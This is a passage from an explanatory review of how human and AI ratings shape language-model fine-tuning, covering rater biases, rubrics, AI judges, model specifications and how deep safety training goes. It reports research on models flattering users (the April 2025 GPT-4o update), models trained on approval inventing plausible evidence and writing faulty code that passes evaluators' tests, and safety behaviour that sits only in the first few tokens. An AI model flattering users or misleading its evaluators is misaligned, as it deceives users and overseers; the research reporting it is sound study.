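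Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the PRISM ratings from late 2023. Length, formatting and refusal language predicted ratings at least as well as text measures of the qualities participants had said they valued, such as factual accuracy. A reward model could therefore learn a lot from features that nobody asked raters to judge. Participants may still have cared about accuracy, because a simple text measure cannot check facts.

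Reward models no longer all favour wordy answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. One, built on a language model called DeBERTa, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one but only 49.5% when it was the concise one. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, by 7.5 to 25 percentage points, perhaps because some developers have overcorrected for the bias towards length.

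Correcting for length can cause other problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that removing one bias can redirect training towards others that remain in the reward model. It cites work in which two methods of reducing the influence of length made a reward model less accurate at predicting preferences. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where raters favoured the longer answer.

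The preference matters most where a mistake could hurt someone. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that the preferred answers were systematically longer, and that answers with higher preference scores tended to be rated worse on safety-critical qualities.

### Assertive wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether raters trust a confident tone. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively. Crowd raters, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

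| Style of answer | Marked by crowd raters | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd raters marked errors in cautious answers about three times as often as in assertive ones, but the researchers found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

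The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, so they are not ideal judges. Their percentages also appear to come from only about 50 to 60 answers per style, so the true error rates are uncertain. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to dismiss as chance.

Pooling the raters' judgments may have caused the labels to miss more errors. In the study's first experiment, several people judged each answer, and the most common verdict became the label. If each of four raters independently has a one-in-four chance of spotting an error, at least three of them will spot it only about 5% of the time. A majority vote therefore hides errors that most raters miss. The agreement scores gave little sign of this problem, since chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which the researchers considered good.

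More assertive answers also received higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning made one model, Llama 2, more assertive than its quality justified, but the models they compared also differed in other ways. Chen and colleagues still cite this 2023 experiment for the effect of assertiveness on perceived accuracy. It is less clear how strongly raters respond to assertiveness in answers from 2026 models.

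### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user when the facts do not warrant it. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined whether raters encourage this, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model used those labels to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won. But any one feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, and truthfulness also helped an answer win.

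A second experiment used pairs of replies to a user who had stated one of 266 misconceptions. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. Five crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, compared each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. A reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the false reply higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. It also scored persuasive agreement higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time.

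This test was demanding because the researchers chose each false reply from 4,096 attempts for its high reward-model score. Ordinary sycophantic answers would probably have been less convincing.

More recent evidence makes the raters look less gullible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user is often appropriate. They used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

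| Source of comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena's votes | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same extent. Community Alignment raters slightly penalised agreement with invalid moral claims, while Arena visitors strongly favoured it. The researchers suggest that how people are asked may matter, since an Arena visitor may pick the answer they personally prefer, while a Community Alignment rater may judge with values more explicitly in mind. Arena visitors also choose between answers to their own questions, so the claims may be their own.

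Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. They still warn that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general. Even a weak preference for agreement can then have a large effect. In Anthropic's data, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time. If agreeableness alone caused this, full training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 35.

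Developers now measure sycophancy before release. Anthropic, for example, has stated that in its own assessment, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and encouraging delusions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known failure involved ratings from ordinary users rather than paid raters. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

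The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

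Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically report sycophancy, which OpenAI had no release test for. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions and later called this the wrong decision.

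The trial with users was not an independent check on the training signal, because it partly measured the same thing. Both relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so if users liked being agreed with, the bias that affected training would also have improved the trial results. A larger trial would have measured more precisely how much users liked the model, but would not have shown whether its advice was good. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials go well.

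### Training on approval

In the GPT-4o case, many users noticed the fault within days. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied errors that people fail to notice. They asked whether training a model on human approval makes its answers more correct or only more convincing.

Wen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model on question answering. The model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. They used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of this kind of task and the other on Arena's votes. They then hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, who had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

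For programming, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model for this task, so they used an automatic reward for passing the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
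|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements on the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena's votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become lazier. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more plausible evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

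Errors like these are harder to catch than a preference for length. Wen and colleagues contrast their results with *A Long Way to Go* (2023), in which a model trained on votes from the question-and-answer website Stack Exchange produced long answers of lower quality. A developer could notice that problem by reading a few answers, but a persuasive argument for a wrong answer may mislead the developer as easily as it misled the evaluators.

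In the first row of the table, evaluators ended up wrong more often than a coin toss would be. Taking a majority vote would lower accuracy further. If five independent evaluators are each right 41.5% of the time, their majority is right only about 34% of the time.

The time limit probably explains much of the evaluators' difficulty with the questions. A passage of that length takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so they could read perhaps a fifth of it and had to rely on the model's argument for the rest. The results therefore apply best to raters who cannot check an answer properly. Wen and colleagues reply that much crowdsourced feedback comes from people who spend even less time, perhaps a minute.

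The finding about persuasion also fits some numbers better than others. In the first row, evaluators' errors rose much more than their approval. If correctness stayed the same, evaluators must also have rejected more of the correct answers, so the trained model had become harder to judge in general, not only more convincing when it was wrong.

The programming result is weaker evidence about human ratings, because no person's judgement went directly into the reward. It does show that automatic checking is only as good as the tests. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their study covered only two kinds of task and did not compare evaluators of different ability.

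### Expertise, time and assistance

When Hosking and colleagues carefully checked the answers themselves, they found many errors that crowd raters had missed. This comparison cannot separate expertise from effort, since the researchers may just have looked harder.

Yang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce legal documents at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 tasks, then asked experienced lawyers to compare them. Individual comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. When the lawyers instead scored documents against a detailed list of criteria, the scores matched the order only 54.2% of the time, and scoring took more than twice as long.

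Pooling all the comparisons for each task worked well, producing rankings whose average correlation with the intended order was 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the scores. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons, or about 17 for each pair of documents if they divided them equally. If 17 independent judges were each right 66.9% of the time, their majority would be right about 93% of the time, so the lawyers' mistakes were probably not widely shared. However, the intended order came from the instructions given to Claude, and a document written to be worse may sometimes have turned out better.

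More time can help raters a great deal. Wen and colleagues identified the hurried evaluators' mistakes in their reading task using correct answers from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But giving more time to the raters who supply training data may not be enough. The judgements behind the reward model in the first row of the table also came from people without a time limit, and the model trained on them still misled the evaluators.

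AI assistance can help raters find errors, for example by criticising an answer, generating tests or having two models argue opposite sides. Wen and colleagues cite promising work on all three, but note that most of it has not tested whether the help works on subtle, misleading errors. Hosking and colleagues, however, cite a 2023 study in which people relied too heavily on a model's explanations when these were convincing but wrong. An assistant trained on the same kind of approval as the model it checks might also miss the same errors.

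### Where raters track the truth

Raters are reliable when a fault is easy to see. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with a reply to a different request, and raters gave the misplaced reply the lower score more than 97% of the time. But they also marked it as less factual, even though being off topic does not make a statement false. Their bad overall impression had evidently affected their judgement of the facts.

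Fine-tuning on human feedback has also made models more truthful. Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 and gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on TruthfulQA, a test based on common misconceptions. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on demonstrations as well as comparisons, so the comparisons may not account for all of the improvement.

Even an imperfect reward model can steer a model towards the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* describes an experiment in which a model was instructed to agree with users' misconceptions, and Claude 2's reward model then selected the best of many answers. Selection made the answers more truthful overall. On the hardest misconceptions, though, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when selecting directly for truth.

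## Do written rules and AI judges make the standard more uniform?

Written rules make judgements more uniform when they settle a question that raters would otherwise answer differently, but they leave many questions open. AI judges can apply the same rules to far more answers than people can. However, they often agree more with one another than with people, so their uniformity can come from a standard that people do not share.

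### From instructions to specifications

The simplest written standard is a set of instructions for raters. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In that evaluation, raters were still to favour an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the task was in a high-stakes field such as loan applications or medical advice.

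Suppose one answer summarises a novel in detail but gets a minor character's name wrong, and another is accurate but only one sentence long. Under the exception, raters should prefer the detailed answer. If the user had asked about a loan agreement, the exception would not apply, so raters should prefer the accurate one. Raters still have to decide what counts as "much more helpful" or "slightly less truthful", so two people can follow the same instructions and choose differently.

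Changing the instructions can also create disagreement. Suppose a developer revises them halfway through a project, and the revision reverses the right choice on 20% of comparisons. Two judgements of the same comparison, made at random times, have a 50% chance of being made under different versions, so even raters who follow their instructions perfectly will disagree 10% of the time.

Developers now also write specifications for the model itself. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) presented the first draft of a document on how the company's models should behave. OpenAI has revised it substantially since, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as an evolving text and a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution and published the current version in January 2026. According to *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically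 Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026), these are the only two official, up-to-date and public documents of their kind. OpenAI's has clearer headings and an explicit hierarchy, in which some rules override others.

### Do detailed criteria raise agreement?

A rubric divides a judgement into written criteria. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of how well models answer medical questions, includes criteria on referring emergencies and asking for missing information. Physicians checked part of it by marking whether an answer met a criterion.

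Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so chance alone would split two physicians on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%, of cases. If we treat every case as having two raters, which was the median, chance-corrected agreement is

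1 − (0.225 / 0.354) ≈ 0.36

InstructGPT's contractors reached about 0.45 on open-ended preferences. The tasks differ too much to rank the results, but physicians clearly did not come close to unanimity, even with medical training and narrow questions. Borgohain and Mariathas also report that in the original HealthBench work, agreement between physicians and agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians both ranged from 55% to 75%. Those figures probably come from a measure that gives extra weight to the rarer verdict.

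Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split on borderline ones. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed, so rewriting a few bad criteria would not have helped much. Differences in general strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement did not come from a few strict physicians.

Missing context and ambiguous wording in a user's question more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. A physician judging advice about a child's medicine, for example, may have to guess the child's weight. Supplying such details could help, but missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. The analysis also cannot separate disagreement between physicians about a particular case from the same physician judging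 it differently on another occasion.

Detailed criteria can produce less agreement than an overall judgement. Yang and colleagues found that experienced lawyers recovered the intended order of legal documents better by comparing them freely than by scoring them against a list of criteria. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of scoring students' written answers, found that human raters agreed more on overall performance than on individual criteria. Only 5 of 31 criteria in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine reached even tentatively acceptable agreement.

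One likely reason is that raters' differences on individual criteria cancel out in the total. If one rater credits a student's sentence as evidence and another credits it as reasoning, they disagree on two criteria but give the same total. A rubric can therefore make a judgement easier to inspect without making raters agree more.

Specific criteria seem to work better than general ones. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that AI judges agreed much more on HealthBench criteria written for a single question than on generic criteria shared across questions. But someone has to anticipate each error and write a criterion for it.

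### Cases the text leaves open

A specification covers far more situations than a rubric for one question, so its writers cannot foresee every conflict between its principles. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, a team that included researchers from Anthropic, searched for such conflicts systematically in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They sampled pairs of values from a list of more than 3,000 and had language models write requests in which the two conflict. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph stating that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats.

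Twelve models answered the requests, and a language model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value. The researchers expected the answers to diverge most where specifications gave unclear guidance. They gave three AI judges the full OpenAI Model Spec and had them check answers from five OpenAI models against it. A majority of the judges flagged all five answers in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly.

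If several very different answers all break the rules, perhaps no answer can satisfy them. For example, a user may ask for information that could be dangerous but has legitimate research uses. Providing it may conflict with the safety rules, while refusing may conflict with the instruction to assume good intentions. However, five models from one company may share a flaw, so the fact that all five fail does not prove that the specification is at fault.

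The AI judges often interpreted the Spec differently. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of 5,000 answers, and chance-corrected agreement among all three was 0.42, about the same as among InstructGPT's raters. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal because the Spec allows a model to push back like a conscientious employee. Claude 4 Sonnet considered it a violation because the Spec allows users to have their own material transformed.

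Some answers complied with the Spec but differed greatly in quality. When a user in danger asked how to build self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself, while others only refused, and the judges passed them all. Fine-tuning on human feedback relies on raters to choose the better of two answers, and when both satisfy a rule, raters have to choose by their own preferences.

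The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so they do not show how often ordinary requests expose such gaps. OpenAI has since revised the Spec. But Zhang and colleagues show how a developer can use disagreement between judges to find passages that need clearer wording or more examples.

### How AI judges apply a text

An AI judge receives a request, one or more answers and some criteria, and returns a verdict, a score or a choice. A developer can put all the criteria in one prompt or use a separate prompt for each. The output can also incorporate the judge's uncertainty. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) averages the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gives it. If a judge gives 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%, the final score is 4.4.

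Small changes to an AI judge's prompt can raise or lower its agreement with human raters. Huynh and colleagues compared AI judges' scores for student essays with human scores. Adding examples and background to the prompt raised GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores for ideas from 0.47 to 0.55. The same additions lowered a Llama model's correlation for organisation from 0.55 to 0.53.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether an AI judge can replace human raters. Researchers collect labels from at least three people on 50 to 100 items, then estimate how often the judge's label is at least as good as a randomly chosen rater's, for example because it is closer to the majority. The test also allows for the judge's lower cost.

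Suppose three raters score an answer 4, 4 and 2, and the AI judge gives it 4. The judge agrees with the majority, while the third rater does not. One item is little evidence, but a judge that did this consistently would be a reasonable substitute for one of the raters.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed the test with at least one of four prompting techniques. This result is encouraging, but the bar was generous because the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of model and prompt on each dataset and needed only one to pass. A developer would still need to test the particular model and prompt they planned to use.

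A test of agreement with human raters also favours AI judges that share the raters' mistakes. If most raters miss a confidently stated error, a judge that misses it too will score higher than one that catches it. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* makes the same point about its own agreement figures, which would fall if a model judged more accurately than the human raters did.

AI judges also bring preferences from their own training. Liao and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judge had written them. A written policy does not necessarily override such preferences. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to classify Wikipedia edits as biased or neutral. Wikipedia's editors considered half of the edits biased. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 marked 83% as biased, while Mistral-Medium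 erred towards calling them neutral. Giving the models Wikipedia's full neutrality policy instead of a minimal definition made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy. These models are old, and newer ones may apply the policy better.

### When AI judges agree

Using several AI judges does not remove a preference they share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as the humans did, but their agreement with the humans was only 58% to 66% as high as the humans' agreement with one another. Most of this gap closed on the one criterion with a checkable answer. Combining judges moved the result towards what the judges had in common, not towards the human scores.

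*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for legal reasoning. Its three AI judges agreed with one another far more than its three human raters did, although both groups ranked the tested systems in the same order.

Clearer rubric wording can make AI judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five AI judges apply rubrics to summaries, dialogue and medical conversations, and identified the criteria on which the judges disagreed most. One of the judges, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote those criteria without seeing any human ratings. The table shows how agreement changed. Agreement with people is a rank correlation for summaries and dialogue, and F1, an accuracy measure, for medical conversations.

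| Text | Agreement among AI judges (alpha) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| Dialogue | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the first increase in agreement among judges met the threshold that Han and Kim had set in advance, and none of the changes in agreement with people was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Rewriting a random selection of the other criteria had almost no effect on how much the judges agreed about summaries, so targeting the disputed criteria did matter. But it made the judges agree more with each other, not noticeably more with the experts.

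Rubrics can bring AI judges closer to people in other settings. In *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of scholarly questions, the best AI judge agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with one another. Adding a rubric narrowed that gap from 12.7 to 9.6 percentage points. Developers therefore need to check agreement with people separately each time they revise a rubric.

### One rule at a time or all at once

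The same AI judge can also apply a rule differently depending on how many other rules are in its prompt. Liao and colleagues tested this with a simplified version of the Model Spec containing 57 rules. Six AI judges assessed 500 conversations, first with all the rules and then with each rule separately. In one conversation, a model told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when its prompt contained only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when the prompt contained all 57 rules.

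Liao and colleagues assume that breaking any one rule breaks the whole set. They count a judge as inconsistent if its overall verdict differs from the most severe verdict it gives on the separate rules. Judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when given two rules and 40% to 80% when given all 57.

Part of this increase would occur even if the judge interpreted every rule the same way. Suppose a conversation breaks no rules, but each separate check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm. With two rules, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4%. With 57, it is

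1 − 0.98^57 ≈ 0.68

A judge that correctly found no violation in the full set would then appear inconsistent 68% of the time, so the rising rate alone is weak evidence that more rules cause a judge to miss more violations.

Comparing individual rules is more convincing because it does not add up false alarms. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules produced significantly different verdicts in the two settings, and judges were almost always more lenient when given the full set of rules. Many of the largest changes were in rules about style, such as being concise or warm, but judges also became more lenient about rules at the top of OpenAI's hierarchy, including one on preventing imminent harm.

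Leniency is not always a mistake. Courts read a law's provisions together, and a rule in favour of short answers may reasonably give way when another rule calls for detail. Liao and colleagues accept this but object that the judge makes the compromise without reporting it, even when the developer intended a rule to be absolute. Their study has no independent set of correct verdicts, so it cannot show which reading is right in each case.

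The difference could affect training, because developers often have a judge check individual rules and combine the verdicts into a reward. A model trained this way may be held to a stricter standard than one whose judge is given the whole text. Liao and colleagues leave the effect on trained models to future work.

Telling judges to go through the rules one by one reduced inconsistency for three of the six models but increased it for two. Training one of the judges, Gemma-4-31B, worked better. The researchers rewarded it when its overall verdict matched its earlier verdicts on separate rules, and its inconsistency on new conversations fell from 71% to 38%. They note that training the separate verdicts to match the overall one would be equally valid. So a developer can make a judge more consistent by making it either stricter or more lenient.

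Rewriting the rules also improved consistency. With two revised versions, 18% and 21% of conversations changed from inconsistent to consistent, while 4% changed the other way. Both revisions added exemptions and stated which rules override others, so the judge had fewer conflicts to settle by itself.

### Whose standard becomes uniform?

A public specification has an advantage over a rater pool's unwritten preferences because outsiders can read it and object to it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to collect such objections. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts where people might reasonably differ. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

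Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. So even when average agreement is 80%, there can be serious disagreement about a specification's most controversial subjects.

The participants did not review the Spec, so the 80% measures how well their preferences matched one model's interpretation of it. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's training instead of the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would help separate the two effects.

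OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. Its staff considered risks that participants judging single answers could not see, such as large-scale political manipulation. Those risks are a good reason not to follow every majority, but this approach leaves the final decision with the company. OpenAI also did not check the final proposals with the participants, and it was less likely to change rules near the top of the hierarchy.

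The people who write a rule and the people affected by it may want different things even when both value the same principle. In the Wikipedia study, Ashkinaze and colleagues also had GPT-4 rewrite biased passages, and crowdworkers compared the results with the editors' corrections. The crowdworkers judged GPT-4's versions more neutral 70% of the time, although GPT-4 had made many changes that the editors did not consider necessary. Training on the crowdworkers' choices would move a model away from the editors' practice while making its writing seem more neutral to many readers.

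## Does what fine-tuning instils last?

Fine-tuning reliably changes how a model answers, and some of its effects extend to requests unlike any in the training data. But those wider effects are uneven, and later training can weaken or reverse them.

### Three readings

Suppose a user asks for a reference letter describing a job their friend never held. Raters prefer answers that decline and offer to write an honest letter instead. There are at least three accounts of what a model learns from many such comparisons.

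A model may learn only a style of answering from fine-tuning on human feedback, such as a polite tone, tidy paragraphs and an apology at the start of certain replies. If so, a few examples should be enough to teach that style, and the answers should change mainly in wording, with their substance staying close to what pretraining produced.

Fine-tuning may instil only dispositions tied to familiar situations, so that a model behaves well on requests close to its training data and inconsistently on others. Such a model would decline to write a false reference but might forge a landlord's statement. It might also write the false reference if the request came in Indonesian or halfway through a long task.

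Or it may acquire general standards, such as not helping to deceive a third party. It would then decline the reference and the landlord's statement alike, in any language, and training on unrelated material would leave this behaviour in place. (Whether even such a lasting disposition would count as a norm is a question for the next section.)

One model can fit different accounts for different traits.

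### A thousand examples

The best-known argument that fine-tuning teaches manner is the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated its answers equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 65% of the time, and equal to or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time.

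These results show that a small set of demonstrations can produce answers people like. They are weaker evidence that nothing deeper was missing, because people's preferences depend partly on length and tone, which are part of the style LIMA had learned.

How LIMA handles sensitive requests seems to depend more on whether the situation is familiar. Only 13 of its training examples involved toxic or malicious requests. It answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when that intent was implicit.

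Critics soon showed that style and skill improve at different speeds. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that about 100 examples were enough to correct a model's format on mathematics and multi-step questions. The answers looked right but were still wrong. Reasoning kept improving with more data, so fine-tuning can add more than format.

Part of the dispute comes from vague terms such as "knowledge". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

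C(T at δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on T when it has access to θ

The program may contain training examples, changes to the weights or a prompt, so the definition lets us compare different ways of adapting a model on one scale. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. The researchers found that programs of 151 kilobytes, about the size of one image, could adapt models to perform well on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or even gigabytes, but much shorter programs achieved the same performance after further training.

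So pretraining makes good performance possible, and later training makes it easy to bring out. The study measured mathematics, translation and instruction following, and avoided calling its models "aligned", so its results don't show whether values are superficial too.

Human ratings contain little information. Each comparison records at most one bit about what a rater prefers, so the choices in Anthropic's 162,000 comparisons from 2022, without the prompts and answers, would fit into about 20 kilobytes. But even a single bit can be important, because it can record whether to refuse a whole class of requests.

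*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) suggests that safety may be one of the more superficial traits that fine-tuning instils. The study isolated the simple part of what fine-tuning had changed and added only that part to the original model. The resulting model was safe and non-toxic on the study's tests, but it still did worse than the fully fine-tuned model on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, the test based on common misconceptions.

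### The first few words

Safety training can be shallow in a more literal way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared fine-tuned models with their pretrained versions, token by token. On harmful material, the two differed mostly in the first few tokens of the answer.

The pretrained Llama-2-7B model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. Starting each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model how a refusal usually continues, so safety training could succeed just by making that opening more likely.

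Reinforcement learning does little to teach the model more than to open with a refusal. The reward model scores answers that the language model writes. Once the language model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so training rarely penalises harmful answers. Demonstrations have a similar gap, because people do not naturally write answers that begin to help with something harmful and then stop.

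Later work mostly confirms the pattern and offers further explanations. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points out that early tokens affect every later prediction and so receive a stronger training signal. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that training on demonstrations and direct preference optimisation (DPO) both leave predictions at later positions close to the pretrained model's.

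Recent studies also show that training need not be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models with DPO in stages. Averaged over three models, its measure of how strongly a model suppresses unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for ordinary DPO. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats shallow safety as normal in current models, but its method moves most of the change from training to a passage in which the model assesses the request before deciding how to answer.

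Fine-tuning may also teach a model more than its behaviour shows. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), a model's internal activity differs more clearly between harmful and harmless text as an answer goes on, though mainly at the special markers that introduce the assistant's turn. The model can therefore contain information that its answer is harmful without using it to stop.

### Bypassed capacities

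Looking inside a model can show what happened to behaviour that training suppressed. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) did this for toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model even by 2024 standards. Training with DPO on program-generated pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered the model's average toxicity score on difficult prompts from 0.453 to 0.208.

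Part of each layer in such a model works through pairs of vectors, which are lists of numbers. A key vector k determines how strongly the current internal state x activates the pair, and a value vector v determines which words become more likely:

contribution = σ(x · k) × v

Here σ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. Lee and colleagues found value vectors that promote insults and obscenities. Training barely changed these vectors or their keys. Instead, many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to shift x away from the toxic keys.

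Suppose x · k was 2 for some prompt before training and −0.5 afterwards. The activation falls from about 1.95 to −0.15, so the insult gets almost no support, even though k and v are unchanged. Lee and colleagues conclude that training bypasses the capacity for toxic language without removing it. They suspect the drift penalty is partly responsible, since it discourages large changes.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) revised this account by measuring how much the toxic vectors matter. Dampening them explained only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of it must come from other parts of the network. Both studies concern only toxicity, so their findings may not generalise to honesty or fairness.

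### Effects beyond the training data

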